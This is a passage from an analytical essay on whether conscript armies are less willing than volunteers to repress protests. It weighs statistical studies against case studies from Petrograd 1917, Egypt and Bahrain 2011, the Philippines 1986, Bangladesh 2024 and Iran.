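- Conscript armies may be larger and more spread out, which would make it easier to send them.
- Rulers may not share the activists' view of conscripts. They may have chosen the conscripts carefully, or believe that fear of punishment will keep them in line.

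The explanation that rulers trust their conscripts weakens the common belief most, because a ruler probably knows more about his army than activists do. The explanation about the size of protests doesn't weaken it, since it would apply even if conscripts were very unreliable. Comparing protests of the same size in similar places would help to tell the two explanations apart.

### Protesters choose their moments too

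Activists also decide which protests happen. Suppose they believe, correctly, that volunteers are more dangerous. Activists facing a volunteer army would then wait for another reason to feel safe, such as a public quarrel between the ruler and his generals. Those facing conscripts would have less need to wait. The protests against volunteer armies in the data would therefore be the ones where those armies were unusually unlikely to shoot. Conscripts could be more restrained in general and still look no different from volunteers in the protests that took place.

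But activists could also be wrong to expect restraint from conscripts, which would make the studies easier to reconcile. People would protest more often against conscript armies because of this expectation, even though conscripts were about as violent as other soldiers. Activists would have few chances to discover their mistake, because the regular army responds to only a small portion of protests, and they might take its absence as a sign of sympathy.

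Both accounts predict more campaigns in countries with conscription and no visible difference in violence, so the existing results can't distinguish between them. Sudden protests, such as those that follow a government raising fuel prices overnight, would be a better test because nobody has had time to judge the army first.

### A campaign has many days in it

Egypt's 2011 uprising lasted 18 days before Mubarak fell. A list of campaigns includes it as one case, with the same weight as a campaign that lasted several years. In a dataset of 36,000 protest-days, it makes up about 0.05 percent of the observations, if each day is one observation. Most of the rest must come from much smaller protests that never threatened the government, so Margulies and Johnson's averages describe what soldiers usually do at protests. A ruler worried about being overthrown cares more about the few days when the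 crowd is huge and the police have failed. Conscripts could behave differently on those days without changing the average much.

Counting by campaign has the opposite weakness. A campaign counts as having a defection if one happens at any point, so longer campaigns have more chances. If the chance of a defection were 1 percent each day, whoever served in the army, a 30-day campaign would have a 26 percent chance of at least one, and a 100-day campaign would have a 63 percent chance. Size probably has a similar effect, because a larger campaign meets more units in more towns. Cebul and Grewal found larger protests in countries with conscription, so some of the extra defection there may come from the size of the protests rather than from anything about conscripts. The earlier test on 48 movements, which linked conscription to disloyalty, could have the same problem.

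It also matters who defects. Dworschak notes that the defections in his campaign data often involve the military leadership. If a conscript army's generals change sides, such data show a defection in a country with conscription, even if no conscript chose to defect.

Powell found something similar in *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy*, which covers more than 170 coups. Conscript armies were significantly more likely than others to oversee a transition to democracy afterwards. Professional officers lead most coups, so conscription seems to go along with differences in how officers behave as well. Perhaps officers have to consider what their conscripts will accept. Countries with conscription may also differ in other ways that make democracy more likely after a coup.

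Results can also change with the size of the defections a study counts. Dahl reported that the link between nonviolent campaigns and large-scale shifts of loyalty disappeared when she and her colleagues used measures that ignored size. Size could matter for conscription too, since conscripts might defect in small groups more often than professionals do without ever taking a large part of the army with them, or the other way round.

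Datasets that rely on news reports will also miss most of the quiet shirking that conscripts seem most likely to choose. A reporter can see that soldiers fired, but not how many of them aimed high. A study of soldiers' behaviour would probably leave out conscripts in the riot police, like those in Egypt's Central Security Forces, because it would count them as police.

### What counts as a conscript army

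The studies also depend on which countries they count as having conscription, and scholars define it differently. Asal, Conrad and Toronto, in *I Want You! The Determinants of Military Conscription*, count any policy that uses force, or the threat of it, to recruit people into the military. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Martial Origins of Democracy*, count only the forced recruitment of citizens for temporary service with little or no pay, and only if the state uses it as its main method of recruitment or at least depends on it. A government that rounds up young men at gunpoint and keeps them for ten years has conscription by the first definition, but probably not by the second.

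Even under an agreed definition, countries would apply their drafts in very different ways. Margulies (2024), writing about conscription and decisions to go to war, notes that drafts vary widely in purpose and enforcement. Atkinson et al. argue that how a country conscripts affects how many casualties its government will tolerate. How a country conscripts could also matter during protests, because exemptions affect how many likely protesters end up in the army.

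According to Good Authority's article, a main reason conscript armies may not show restraint is that governments rarely conscript as widely as they intend to. Some exclude groups they consider disloyal, and legal exemptions, weak enforcement and corruption keep others out. The remaining soldiers may identify more with the regime than with the protesters.

The finding of no difference therefore applies to drafts as governments run them, including the biased ones. A truly universal draft might still make a difference, because an average over universal and biased drafts can be zero even if the universal ones have an effect. To find out, researchers would need data on who actually serves, which a record of whether a country has a draft doesn't provide.

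### Which countries draft their soldiers

Governments don't adopt conscription at random. Asal and colleagues studied more than 100 countries over 200 years to find out which ones do.

Former British colonies were far less likely to use conscription. Asal and colleagues trace this to the English Civil War of the 1640s and Oliver Cromwell's later use of a standing army for repression, which left the English with a distaste for standing armies and compulsory service that they passed on to their colonies. Democracies were also less likely to have a draft. More militarised countries and those in a war or long-running rivalry with another state were more likely to have one. Economic development made no apparent difference.

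Most of these factors could also affect protests or how governments respond to them, which makes them possible confounders. In a democracy, for example, people have less need for a campaign to overthrow the government because they can vote it out, and elected governments may be more reluctant to send soldiers against a crowd. If a study ignored democracy, conscription would seem to cause both more campaigns and more deployment of soldiers, even if it caused neither.

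Rivalry with a neighbour might similarly make deployment more likely, because a government that expects attack from abroad can more easily claim that protesters are foreign agents. Militarised states are probably also more willing to use the army at home. So the higher rate of deployment that Margulies and Johnson found could reflect the kind of country that keeps a draft rather than the draft itself.

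Cebul and Grewal controlled for factors like these, which makes their result much stronger than a simple comparison of countries. But they couldn't control for how far a ruler trusts his conscripts, because nobody has a good measure of it. That trust may affect both whether he keeps the draft and whether he uses the army against protesters. If rulers who stop trusting their conscripts abolish the draft, the countries that still have one would be those where conscripts are most reliable, and studies would underestimate how often conscripts refuse in general.

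A comparison of former British and French colonies would mix the effects of conscription with those of the police forces, courts and parliaments that Britain also left behind. Any of these could change how people protest and how governments respond. A colony did not choose its coloniser because of how its future army would treat protesters, but British rule would work as a natural experiment only if it affected later protests through conscription alone.

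The best evidence would come from countries that ended or introduced conscription, because we could compare the same country before and after. Many countries abolished it after the Cold War, but some of them also became democracies, joined alliances or made peace with their neighbours at around the same time. Any of those changes may have affected their protests.

### The years that each study covers

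The end of the Cold War may also explain some of the disagreement more directly. Cebul and Grewal's data begin in 1945, so they include the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the uprisings in Eastern Europe in 1989, while Margulies and Johnson's begin in 1997.

The uprisings of 1989 were all against governments with conscript armies, but they were also closely connected. Protesters in one country copied their neighbours, and all of them could see that Gorbachev was not going to send Soviet troops. A statistical model that treats the uprisings as independent may overstate how much we can learn from them about conscription. Even if conscription played little part in any of them, each would still be counted as a campaign that began in a country with a draft.

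By 1997, many of the countries that had drafted soldiers in 1989 were democracies, and some were about to end the draft, so the countries with conscription in the later data are a different group from those in the earlier data. Repeating Cebul and Grewal's analysis for only the years after 1996 would be an easy way to check how much this matters. If the effect of conscription became much smaller, that would suggest their result came mainly from the earlier decades.

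### The claim the statistics support

From 1945 to 2013, nonviolent campaigns began about twice as often in countries with conscription as in comparable countries without it, possibly because people expect conscripts to hold back. But there is no good evidence that conscript armies do hold back once a ruler deploys them.

The evidence that replacing conscripts with machines, while keeping a smaller professional force, would change how soldiers behave at protests is weak, but there is better evidence that it would change how many people dare to protest. If Cebul and Grewal are right about why campaigns begin, ending the draft would make protests rarer even if the remaining soldiers were just as reluctant to shoot as the conscripts had been, because activists would lose a visible sign that the army might hold back. But if countries with drafts have more campaigns for other reasons, such as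 the kind of state that tends to keep a draft, ending it might change very little.

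## Five uprisings with conscript and volunteer armies

Averages over thousands of protest-days can hide the few uprisings in which a ruler's survival depended on soldiers' loyalty. Conscripts filled the ranks in Petrograd in February 1917 and in Egypt in 2011, while volunteers served in the Philippines in 1986, Bahrain in 2011 and Bangladesh in 2024. If conscripts defect more readily, Nicholas II and Hosni Mubarak should have lost their armies to defections in the ranks, while Ferdinand Marcos, the king of Bahrain and Sheikh Hasina should have kept theirs. Only Petrograd and Bahrain fit that prediction, and in both places something other than recruitment explains much of the result.

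### Petrograd, February 1917

Specially trained guards regiments formed the core of the capital's peacetime garrison, which stayed loyal to the tsar in the revolution of 1905. *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* describes how the army used up that core in the campaigns of 1914 to 1916. By 1917 most soldiers in and around the city were poorly trained wartime recruits in reserve battalions, whose main job was to prepare replacements for the front. Like the old guardsmen, they were mostly peasants. Many had already fought, and one company in each reserve infantry regiment consisted entirely of men who had been at the front and recovered. Unlike peacetime conscripts, who can expect to go home after their term, these men could expect to be sent to the trenches.

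On 25 February Nicholas, who was at army headquarters in Mogilev, ordered General Khabalov to end the disorder in the capital. Troops fired on the crowds the next day, and about 100 people died in the clashes. Danilov, in *On the issue of the trigger of the armed uprising in Petrograd*, treats the order and the shootings together as the trigger of the mutiny. His focus on the emperor's decisions made him likely to find the cause there, but the timing supports his account.

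The training squad of the Volynsky regiment was one of the units that fired on demonstrators, but that night its soldiers resolved not to do so again. One of their leaders was Timofey Kirpichnikov, a sergeant who had fought on the Austrian front and was known for being strict. When their commander came to the barracks on the morning of 27 February, they shot him dead. The army had picked these men for promotion, so a lack of prospects can't explain why they were among the first to rebel.

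The mutiny then spread quickly. Taylor, in *The Army and the Revolution, 1917*, puts the garrison at 180,000 men, of whom over 65,000 (36 percent) mutinied that day and over 170,000 (about 94 percent) had joined the insurrection by 1 March, two days later. Other estimates of the garrison run to 300,000, partly because historians disagree about which troops to include. The authorities sent a hand-picked force to arrest the ringleaders, but on the way most of the men left the ranks and disappeared into the crowd. The few who remained warned their officer that they would not fire.

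This is roughly what we would expect if soldiers decide by watching each other. Once a third of the garrison was in the streets with rifles, staying loyal was probably the more dangerous choice. So we can't infer from the 170,000 how many would have refused an order to shoot if nobody else had.

The officers were in a poor position to stop it. Soldiers outnumbered them by about forty-five to one, and the army had always been short of good non-commissioned officers. Fewer than one officer in ten had been a regular before 1914. In January a secret police report had warned that, if mass protests broke out, only the pre-war career officers would keep their oath, a version of the belief that professionals are more reliable.

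After conscripts took the capital from Nicholas, the career generals kept the army together but decided not to retake the city for him. Nicholas sent General Ivanov towards the capital and assigned him several divisions from the front. On 1 March the chief of staff, General Alekseev, told Ivanov to hold back because he expected stiff resistance and thought a committee of the Duma, the parliament, had restored order. On 2 March Alekseev polled the commanders of the fronts, who unanimously supported abdication. Taylor thinks they mainly wanted order restored so that they could get on with the war.

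Petrograd is still the best case for the belief about conscripts, because soldiers refused orders on a massive scale and the refusal began in the lower ranks, against the commanders' wishes. But it happened in the third year of a disastrous war, and Taylor argues that war and revolution rarely combine to give ordinary soldiers a decisive role. The same empire had survived the 1905 revolution with a conscript army because, as *Mutiny amid Repression* shows, the garrisons that had mutinied went back to suppressing the uprising in December.

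Mutiny was also a poor predictor of whether soldiers would refuse to act against a crowd. A later wave included 202 mutinies, most of them between April and July 1906. Official sources confirm that soldiers refused to fire on or disperse a crowd in only 23 of these, although the true number was probably about twice that.

### Egypt, January and February 2011

Within a week, the same protesters in Egypt faced conscripts from two forces, first the riot police (the Central Security Forces) and then the army. The riot police generally received the conscripts with the least schooling.

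The riot police conscripts obeyed their officers. From 25 January they fought the protesters with tear gas, batons and shotguns. On 28 January the crowds overwhelmed them in Cairo and other cities, and by evening the police had left the streets. An official inquiry later counted at least 846 deaths in the uprising, many of them from police fire. Some conscripts took off their uniforms and went home once they had lost, but there is little sign that many refused orders beforehand.

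Central Security conscripts had rebelled before, in February 1986, when thousands rioted over a rumour that the government would add a year to their three years of service. Mubarak sent in the army, also made up largely of conscripts, and it crushed the revolt.

Mubarak ordered the army into the cities on 28 January 2011, as the police were losing. Protesters climbed onto the tanks, shook hands with the crews and chanted that the army and the people were one hand. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the people and called their demands legitimate. Two days later, soldiers mostly stood by while Mubarak's supporters, some of them on horses and camels, attacked the crowd in Tahrir Square. On 10 February the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, made up of the top generals, met without Mubarak, who resigned the next day. A few officers had publicly joined the protest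 by then, but no unit had.

It is unclear whether anyone ordered the army to shoot, and therefore whether any soldier disobeyed. The generals at first let people believe that they had refused such an order, but Field Marshal Tantawi, who headed the council, later denied that the army had ever received one. If he was right, the conscripts in the tanks never had to decide whether to obey an order to shoot.

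The generals may have held back because they doubted that their conscripts would obey. If so, the conscripts were important even though they did nothing. But the same army used force later, when the generals were in power. In October 2011 soldiers shot at a mostly Coptic Christian protest outside the state television building in Cairo and drove armoured vehicles into it, killing at least two dozen people. In July 2013, days after the army had removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, troops killed more than 50 of his supporters outside a Republican Guard building. These crowds were easier targets because they were smaller than the one in Tahrir Square and soldiers could more easily see them as outsiders, but the generals clearly had conscripts who would fire.

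In *Endgames*, Bou Nassif argues that rulers who fear coups shape their armies to prevent them, and that the method they choose affects what officers do in an uprising. One method is to build up the police as a counterweight to the army. This makes a coup harder, but it also tends to unite the officers in their dislike of the police and makes them less willing to rescue the ruler when the police fail. If this applies to Egypt, Mubarak's large interior ministry gave the generals a reason to let him fall.

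The generals also lost little by abandoning Mubarak. Their council appointed itself to run the transition, took over the power to make laws and influenced the constitution of December 2012 (Neu 2018). Seven months later, the army removed Morsi. An army that expects to hold this much power after an uprising has little need of the president.

### Bahrain, February and March 2011

Protests began in Bahrain three days after Mubarak resigned, and demonstrators occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama, imitating the occupation of Tahrir Square. Police cleared it before dawn on 17 February and killed several people. On 18 February soldiers fired on marchers who were trying to return, and fatally wounded one. The crown prince then pulled the army back, and the protesters reoccupied the roundabout for almost a month. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United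 Arab Emirates crossed into the country. The king declared a state of emergency the next day, and on 16 March his forces cleared the roundabout for good.

All of these forces were volunteers, but the government kept Shia citizens almost entirely out of the army and largely out of the riot police. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia Muslims, while the ruling Al Khalifa family is Sunni, and the government doubted that Shia would fight other Shia for a Sunni king. Bahrain has few Sunni citizens, so the government recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen and gave many of them citizenship. After the protests started, recruiters in Pakistan advertised for former soldiers and riot-control instructors to serve in Bahrain's National Guard.

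This policy cut most of the ties that make fraternization possible. A Pakistani recruit in the riot police might speak little Arabic, and he had no relatives among the protesters. His job, housing and right to live in Bahrain all depended on the government. Many protesters demanded an end to the naturalisation of foreign Sunnis, so he would probably have been sent home if they had won.

Political scientist Holger Albrecht warns against reading too much into the sectarian divide. He and his colleague interviewed more than 100 soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. In The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, he argues that a soldier's place in the hierarchy explains more than his identity. In Bahrain, members of the ruling family held the senior commands and would have lost them under political reform. Their subordinates had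 little room to act on their private views, because commanders in such a small country could easily monitor and punish them. Virtually all the subordinates obeyed orders.

Albrecht is right that supervision mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the recruitment policy. Commanders can watch a small force of outsiders closely because few of its members want to leave. If half of the soldiers had been Shia, the same officers would have had many more people to watch and much less reason to trust the men doing the watching. In addition, most of the evidence comes from people who obeyed, who have a motive to stress how little choice they had.

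Bahrain fits the belief that volunteer armies repress, but the exclusion of the Shia may have mattered more than the use of volunteers. An army of Shia volunteers might have split. The government could not draft all young men equally without ending up with a mostly Shia rank and file. Rulers like Bahrain's therefore have a reason to avoid conscription, and their soldiers also have the fewest ties to the crowd. Some of the apparent loyalty of volunteers may come from this lack of ties rather than from volunteering.

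### The Philippines, February 1986

Philippine law permitted a draft, but Marcos filled his armed forces with volunteers and more than doubled their size after he declared martial law in 1972. In February 1986 he claimed victory in a presidential election that most observers thought he had stolen from Corazon Aquino.

Officers were the first to break with Marcos. A group of colonels and younger officers called the Reform the Armed Forces Movement had been planning a coup. They resented corruption and the promotion of officers for loyalty to Marcos and his chief of staff, General Fabian Ver. When Marcos discovered the plot, the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and Ver's deputy, General Fidel Ramos, barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila on 22 February. They had a few hundred soldiers, and Ver's forces could have overrun them.

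That evening Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, asked people over the radio to go and protect the rebels. Hundreds of thousands filled the avenue between the camps. In most uprisings soldiers decide how to respond to a crowd that has already gathered. This crowd gathered because some soldiers had already defected, although the protests against the election had given the rebels reason to expect support.

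A column of marines with armoured vehicles advanced on the camps on 23 February. People knelt in front of it, prayed and offered the soldiers food and flowers, and the general in command turned it around. The next morning Colonel Braulio Balbas, a career marine officer, received repeated orders to shell the rebel headquarters at close range. He refused by shirking. He kept replying that he was still positioning his guns, and he never fired. That same morning, Marcos's side told Colonel Antonio Sotelo to attack with his helicopters, but he landed them inside the rebel camp and joined the rebels. Very few people had died by the time Marcos left the country on 25 February.

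Neu finds that armies are more likely to defect when a ruler's methods of controlling them, such as promoting officers for loyalty, have damaged their ability to do their job. This fits the reformers well but the marines less well, since the marines' commanders had stayed with Marcos until they met the crowd. Her own example from the Philippines illustrates a different finding, that defection becomes more likely as a campaign grows, because its size shows how widely people support it. The marines may simply have stopped because going on meant driving armoured vehicles over praying civilians, whatever their commanders thought about promotions. Marcos may also have made it easier for them to stop when he refused, on live television, Ver's request to attack while civilians surrounded the camp, which gave every hesitant officer a reason to hold back.

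Nobody knows how many privates would have fired if Balbas had given the order. In each of these units the soldiers followed their immediate commander, whether he turned back, stalled or changed sides. The number of soldiers who individually decided to defect could have been small.

### Bangladesh, July and August 2024

Bangladesh also has an all-volunteer army. The 2024 protests began over a rule that reserved 30 percent of public jobs for descendants of those who had fought for independence, and they grew into a movement to remove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is the best account of what the security forces did and estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died. Police and paramilitary forces, including the Rapid Action Battalion and the border guards, did most of the shooting,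 and they were volunteers too.

Hasina deployed the army and imposed a national curfew on 20 July. OHCHR documented three occasions on which soldiers deliberately fired at protesters, two of them on that first day. In the Mohammadpur district of Dhaka, soldiers fired several volleys at a crowd on the orders of their commander and of a civilian who appeared to be a magistrate. The army also protected other forces that were killing people. When police and the Rapid Action Battalion cleared the highway from Dhaka to Chittagong on 20 and 21 July, soldiers stood behind them and shielded them from the crowd. A former senior official said the army's main task was to "boost the courage" of the police.

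Many junior and mid-level officers were reluctant to shoot from the beginning, according to witnesses who included serving officers. Some avoided it without openly disobeying orders. One commander told his subordinates to fire only at "miscreants", a word vague enough that they could decide it applied to nobody in front of them. On 3 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, called a large meeting of officers, and several said they did not want to shoot at their compatriots.

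The next day was the deadliest of the protests up to then. At least 91 people died, according to Reuters' *The online meet with Bangladesh's Army chief that sealed Hasina's fate* (2024), and the government imposed a new curfew. Waker and his generals met that night and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce it. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports that he then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. She fled to India on 5 August. She had appointed Waker only in June, according to The Week's *Why Bangladesh army chief decided to withdraw support to Sheikh Hasina* (2024). He was also related to her by marriage.

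Army units still behaved differently on the last day. In most places soldiers stood aside and let the marchers into Dhaka, and in some they separated protesters from the police. But outside the Jamuna Future Park shopping centre, one soldier in a line of about twenty aimed at a man and shot him in the head. The soldiers then fired about 20 more rounds as they advanced. Witnesses recalled that the crowd had been cheerful because they thought the soldiers were there to protect them. OHCHR also heard that some units in Dhaka under officers loyal to Hasina's party took a harder line, which suggests that a protester's safety depended a lot on which commander's troops he met.

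Being career soldiers gave the Bangladeshi troops one motive for restraint. Bangladesh is among the largest contributors of troops to UN peacekeeping, and a mission abroad pays a soldier far more than service at home. The UN excludes anyone it reasonably believes has violated human rights, and it reminded the Bangladeshi authorities of this during the protests. OHCHR reports that the risk of exclusion helped to make officers reluctant to order shooting. Some of the armoured vehicles at one of the shootings were already painted white for peacekeeping. In Bangladesh, shooting could ruin a soldier's career, whereas the usual argument is that professionals obey because refusing could ruin theirs. A conscript going home in a year would not have had this reason to hold back.

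This evidence calls for caution because the army did not answer the inquiry's written questions or agree to meetings, and the officers who testified did so after Hasina had fallen, when it was useful to say they had been reluctant. The UN also has an interest in showing that its rules work. Most of the witnesses were officers, so there is little information on what privates thought. The reluctance itself is easier to believe than any single explanation for it, because the generals made their decision on 4 August, when they could not be sure that Hasina would lose.

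In Neu's account of the campaign that brought down Bangladesh's military ruler, Hussain Muhammad Ershad, in 1990, junior officers defected while senior ones stayed loyal.

### Recruitment and outcome in eight uprisings

The table adds Algeria, Syria and Iran, all of which have conscription.

| Uprising | Ranks of the army | Who first withheld force | What the rest of the army did | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
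| Petrograd 1917 | Wartime conscripts | Privates and sergeants | Nearly the whole garrison mutinied, and the generals backed abdication | Abdicated |
| Philippines 1986 | Volunteers | Colonels, a deputy chief of staff and the defence minister | Other commanders stalled or switched sides | Fled |
| Egypt 2011 | Conscripts | Generals | Stayed united and stood by | Resigned |
| Bahrain 2011 | Volunteers, many foreign, almost no Shia | Almost nobody | Obeyed | Survived |
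| Syria 2011 | Conscripts | Conscripts and junior officers, who deserted | Senior officers stayed loyal and the army fought on | Survived until 2024 |
| Algeria 2019 | Conscripts and volunteers | Generals | Stayed in barracks | Resigned, but the regime survived |
| Bangladesh 2024 | Volunteers | Junior officers, then generals | Mostly stood by on the last day | Fled |
| Iran 2026 | Conscripts | No large group | Did not side with the protesters | Survived the protests |

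The ruler fell in three of the five countries with conscripts and in two of the three with volunteers. The difference is too small, and the cases too few, to help determine whether recruitment matters.

The column on who first withheld force is more informative. Ordinary soldiers defected first only in Petrograd and Syria. Both armies had conscripts, which gives the belief some support, but only one of the two rulers fell. Officers defected first in Egypt, Algeria, Bangladesh and the Philippines, and in all four they are career soldiers. So a ruler who worries mainly about privates is probably guarding against the less common danger.

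### What separates the rulers who fell from those who survived

Every ruler in the table who fell during the uprising had lost senior commanders, and every ruler who survived it had kept them. This is closer to a description of the outcome than an explanation of it, because a ruler whose generals have abandoned him has more or less fallen already. It would be more useful to know what an observer could have seen beforehand.

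The commanders' own prospects are one such factor. Egypt's generals could expect to keep their army, their budgets and probably their influence without Mubarak, and Bangladesh's could expect to go on serving without Hasina. The Al Khalifa officers in Bahrain could not expect to keep their positions if their family lost power. Philippine officers were divided in the same way. Ver, who had risen through his closeness to Marcos, wanted to attack, while the reformers, whose promotions Marcos's favourites had blocked, were the first to defect.

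Soldiers also had far fewer ties to protesters in Bahrain than in Petrograd, where they lived among the strikers for months. But ties alone did not produce mass desertion in Syria, where many conscripts came from the same Sunni communities as the protesters. Assad's commanders limited desertions in the first months by having several overlapping security services watch the troops, according to The Washington Post, and mass desertion came only when that control weakened. Ties seem to influence what soldiers want to do, while supervision affects whether they can do it.

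Soldiers also tend to follow the commander directly above them. The same interviews covered Yemen in 2011, where General Ali Mohsen took much of his division over to the opposition. His men followed him largely because he paid their salaries himself. In both Manila and Yemen, a few officers' decisions determined what whole units did, so a count of defecting soldiers would greatly exaggerate how many had individually chosen to defect.

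All of these explanations were made after the result was known, which weakens them. An analyst who knows that Bangladesh's army stood aside will find ties and career interests that seem to explain it. If the army had crushed the protests, the same analyst could have pointed to Waker's family connection with Hasina, the army's protection of the police and the shootings of 20 July. A fairer test would be to rate each army's commanders, ties and supervision before an uprising.

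### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Historians and journalists pay much more attention to uprisings in which the army abandoned a ruler or killed a great many people than to protests that soldiers dispersed routinely or that the ruler handled without soldiers. Any list of well-known cases therefore includes too many dramatic defections, whether the soldiers were conscripts or volunteers.

The choice of cases can also make either kind of army look riskier for a ruler, even if every event is reported accurately. In the table, the ruler fell in 60 percent of the uprisings against conscript armies and 67 percent of those against volunteers. Myanmar's army was made up of volunteers, at least officially, when it crushed the uprisings of 1988, 2007 and 2021. Adding those three lowers the volunteers' figure to two in six, or 33 percent, and makes conscripts look much riskier. If we instead add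 Iran in 2009, Belarus in 2020 and Kazakhstan in 2022, which all have conscription and where the rulers survived, the conscripts' figure drops to three in eight, or 38 percent, and volunteers look riskier.

The data on 36,000 protest-days mostly avoid this problem because they include protests that almost nobody remembers. They are a better guide to how often armies use violence, but they leave out details such as Balbas and his guns or the vague order to fire only at "miscreants".

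## How rulers keep conscripts away from protesters

A ruler who doubts his conscripts can make sure they rarely face protesters by choosing which young men the army drafts, where they serve, who commands them and which force responds to protests. Governments also make these choices for other reasons, such as preventing coups or saving money, so the choices alone don't prove that the ruler feared his conscripts. Whatever the motive, a conscript who spends the uprising at a distant supply depot isn't ordered to act against protesters, an order he might have refused.

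### Choosing whom to draft

The simplest method is to leave a distrusted group out of the army. Israel does not draft most of its Arab citizens, and Bahrain, which relies on volunteers, recruits almost no Shia.

Even a partial exclusion can matter a lot, because a soldier who sympathises with the protesters may not dare to refuse orders on his own. If one young man in five comes from a region in revolt and the draft takes everyone equally, about 62 percent of ten-man squads will include at least two soldiers from that region. If exemptions cut the region's share of the army to one in twenty, about 9 percent will.

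The ways out of Iran's draft favour people with money and connections, so they don't obviously help the ruler. Good Authority describes the draft as widespread and well enforced, but men can avoid service on medical grounds, through professional or government training programmes, or because of family obligations. Until recently they could legally pay for an exemption, and wealthier men still commonly bribe their way out. The protests that began in December 2025 were about inflation and a collapsing currency, which hurt the poorer families whose sons do serve.

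### Distance and unarmed work

A ruler can also draft everyone and station them far from home. The Soviet army usually posted conscripts outside their home republics. A Georgian private in Russia had no relatives in the town around his barracks and got most of his news from his officers. The army also sent many men from Central Asia and the Caucasus to construction battalions, where they got little weapons training. By 1990 several republics were demanding that their young men serve at home.

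Using soldiers from far away helps a ruler less if they have time to get to know the crowd. In May 1989 people in Beijing surrounded army convoys from other parts of China, fed the soldiers and argued with them for days, and the convoys pulled back. But within two weeks, on the night of 3 June, troops from several military regions advanced again and shot their way into the city, as the leadership wanted.

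Giving conscripts unarmed work keeps them away from protesters more reliably, because commanders don't send cooks or clerks to disperse marches. Iran assigns many of its conscripts to noncombat roles. These conscripts still help the government repress protests, since each one who drives a lorry or guards a warehouse frees a more trusted man to carry a rifle.

### Stacking the command

Stacking means filling posts or units with members of the ruler's own ethnic, sectarian or regional group. A ruler who stacks only the officer corps can leave the draft as it is. This relies on soldiers following their immediate commanders, as they did in Manila in 1986, and on officers from the ruler's group staying loyal because they expect to lose everything if the government falls.

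According to Dworschak, governments that fear coups tend to promote officers for their ethnic, religious or family ties, rotate top commanders so that none builds a following, and discourage joint exercises. These practices frustrate capable officers from other groups and make the army worse at its job. Frequent rotation also means that a commander may hardly know the men whose loyalty he is supposed to watch.

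Stacking also doesn't change what the privates want, so it has to come with close supervision, which takes reliable people. If ten trusted men can watch a hundred conscripts, a ruler who sends 10,000 conscripts into the streets needs 1,000 trusted men to watch them. He may prefer to send the 1,000 to do the job themselves.

### Dividing the forces, for two different reasons

Dworschak has the best statistical evidence on when parallel forces work. He distinguishes two reasons why governments divide their security forces. A ruler who fears a coup wants "counterbalancing", in which separate forces are strong enough to check each other. Such a ruler often keeps the forces badly trained and unable to cooperate, because a capable army could overthrow the ruler. Other governments want forces that specialise in different tasks, which Dworschak calls "differentiation". India, for example, has a large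 conventional army to deter Pakistan and separate units trained to fight insurgents. It faced several campaigns in the 1990s and had no defections in his data, although its forces were highly divided.

To measure this, he built an index from the number of forces, *j*, and each one's share of total personnel, *s*:

index = 2√*j* + the sum of all the *s*²

A country with a single force scores 2 + 1 = 3 on Dworschak's index. A country with one army holding 70 percent of the personnel and four forces holding 7.5 percent each scores about 5. Unlike the effective number of forces, the index is higher when forces are unequal in size, because a small unit beside a big army may well be specialised.

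The index still doesn't show why a government divided its forces, so he let its effect vary with a country's coup risk, which he measured by the strength of civil society, the regime's legitimacy and any recent coups. Where that risk is low, a high score probably reflects specialisation.

His data cover 928 campaign-years (one campaign in one year) from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. The outcome was whether any part of the security forces switched sides that year. He used a Bayesian two-level logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of defection. The two levels let each country have its own underlying tendency towards defection, and the Bayesian method gives a probability that each effect is above or below zero.

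At low coup risk, moving from 3 to 5 on the index lowered the estimated probability of defection from 76 percent to 14 percent. Each extra point cut the odds by roughly three-quarters, and the estimated probability that the effect was negative was 98 percent. At high coup risk, more divided forces went with more defection, but the estimated probability that this effect was positive was only 83 percent. This helps explain why studies such as Lutscher's, which did not separate the two motives, linked very divided forces to defection.

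The fall from 76 percent overstates the typical effect, because it is for a country at the very bottom of the coup-risk scale with only one security force. Defections occurred in just 22 percent of the campaign-years with data. At the median coup risk, Dworschak's published coefficients give a fall from about 42 percent to about 16 percent, which is still large.

Information on whether anyone defected was missing for 336 of the 928 campaign-years, and the main model estimated those values along with its other unknowns. The result held up without the estimated values, and weakened slightly without India, the most extreme case.

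The result is also about side-switching, so we can learn little from it about whether privates in specialised units shirk. Dworschak argues that a force with the training and equipment to control a crowd stays loyal because it expects to win.

His example is Tunisia, which had conscription throughout. Under Habib Bourguiba the army was well funded, and when the government called it out against unrest in 1978 and 1984, soldiers resented the work but Dworschak found no accounts of insubordination. Bourguiba's successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor. In 2011, by this account, the first units to fail him were the ones least able to handle large crowds. The different outcome under the same draft suggests that conscription alone does not decide whether soldiers obey. But the 2011 uprising was much bigger than the earlier ones, and other troops may have stood aside mainly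 because they could see that Ben Ali was losing.

### Iran, 1978–79

Iran has had a conscript army in both of its major confrontations with protesters since the 1970s. The army fell apart during the 1979 revolution and played little part in the later confrontation.

The shah had a feared secret police and an Imperial Guard of hand-picked troops, but few police trained or equipped for riots. As protests grew in 1978, he relied on the army, whose lower ranks were mostly conscripts. His government declared martial law in Tehran and other cities, and on 8 September soldiers fired into a crowd at Tehran's Jaleh Square and killed dozens of people.

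For the next five months, the army had to keep facing the same population. Protesters put flowers in soldiers' rifles. From exile, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini told soldiers to leave their barracks, and many did. Officers sometimes pulled units off the streets to limit their contact with the crowds. On 11 December, soldiers opened fire on their own officers at the Lavizan barracks in Tehran, where the Imperial Guard was based. By January 1979, about 1,000 soldiers were deserting each day, by common estimates.

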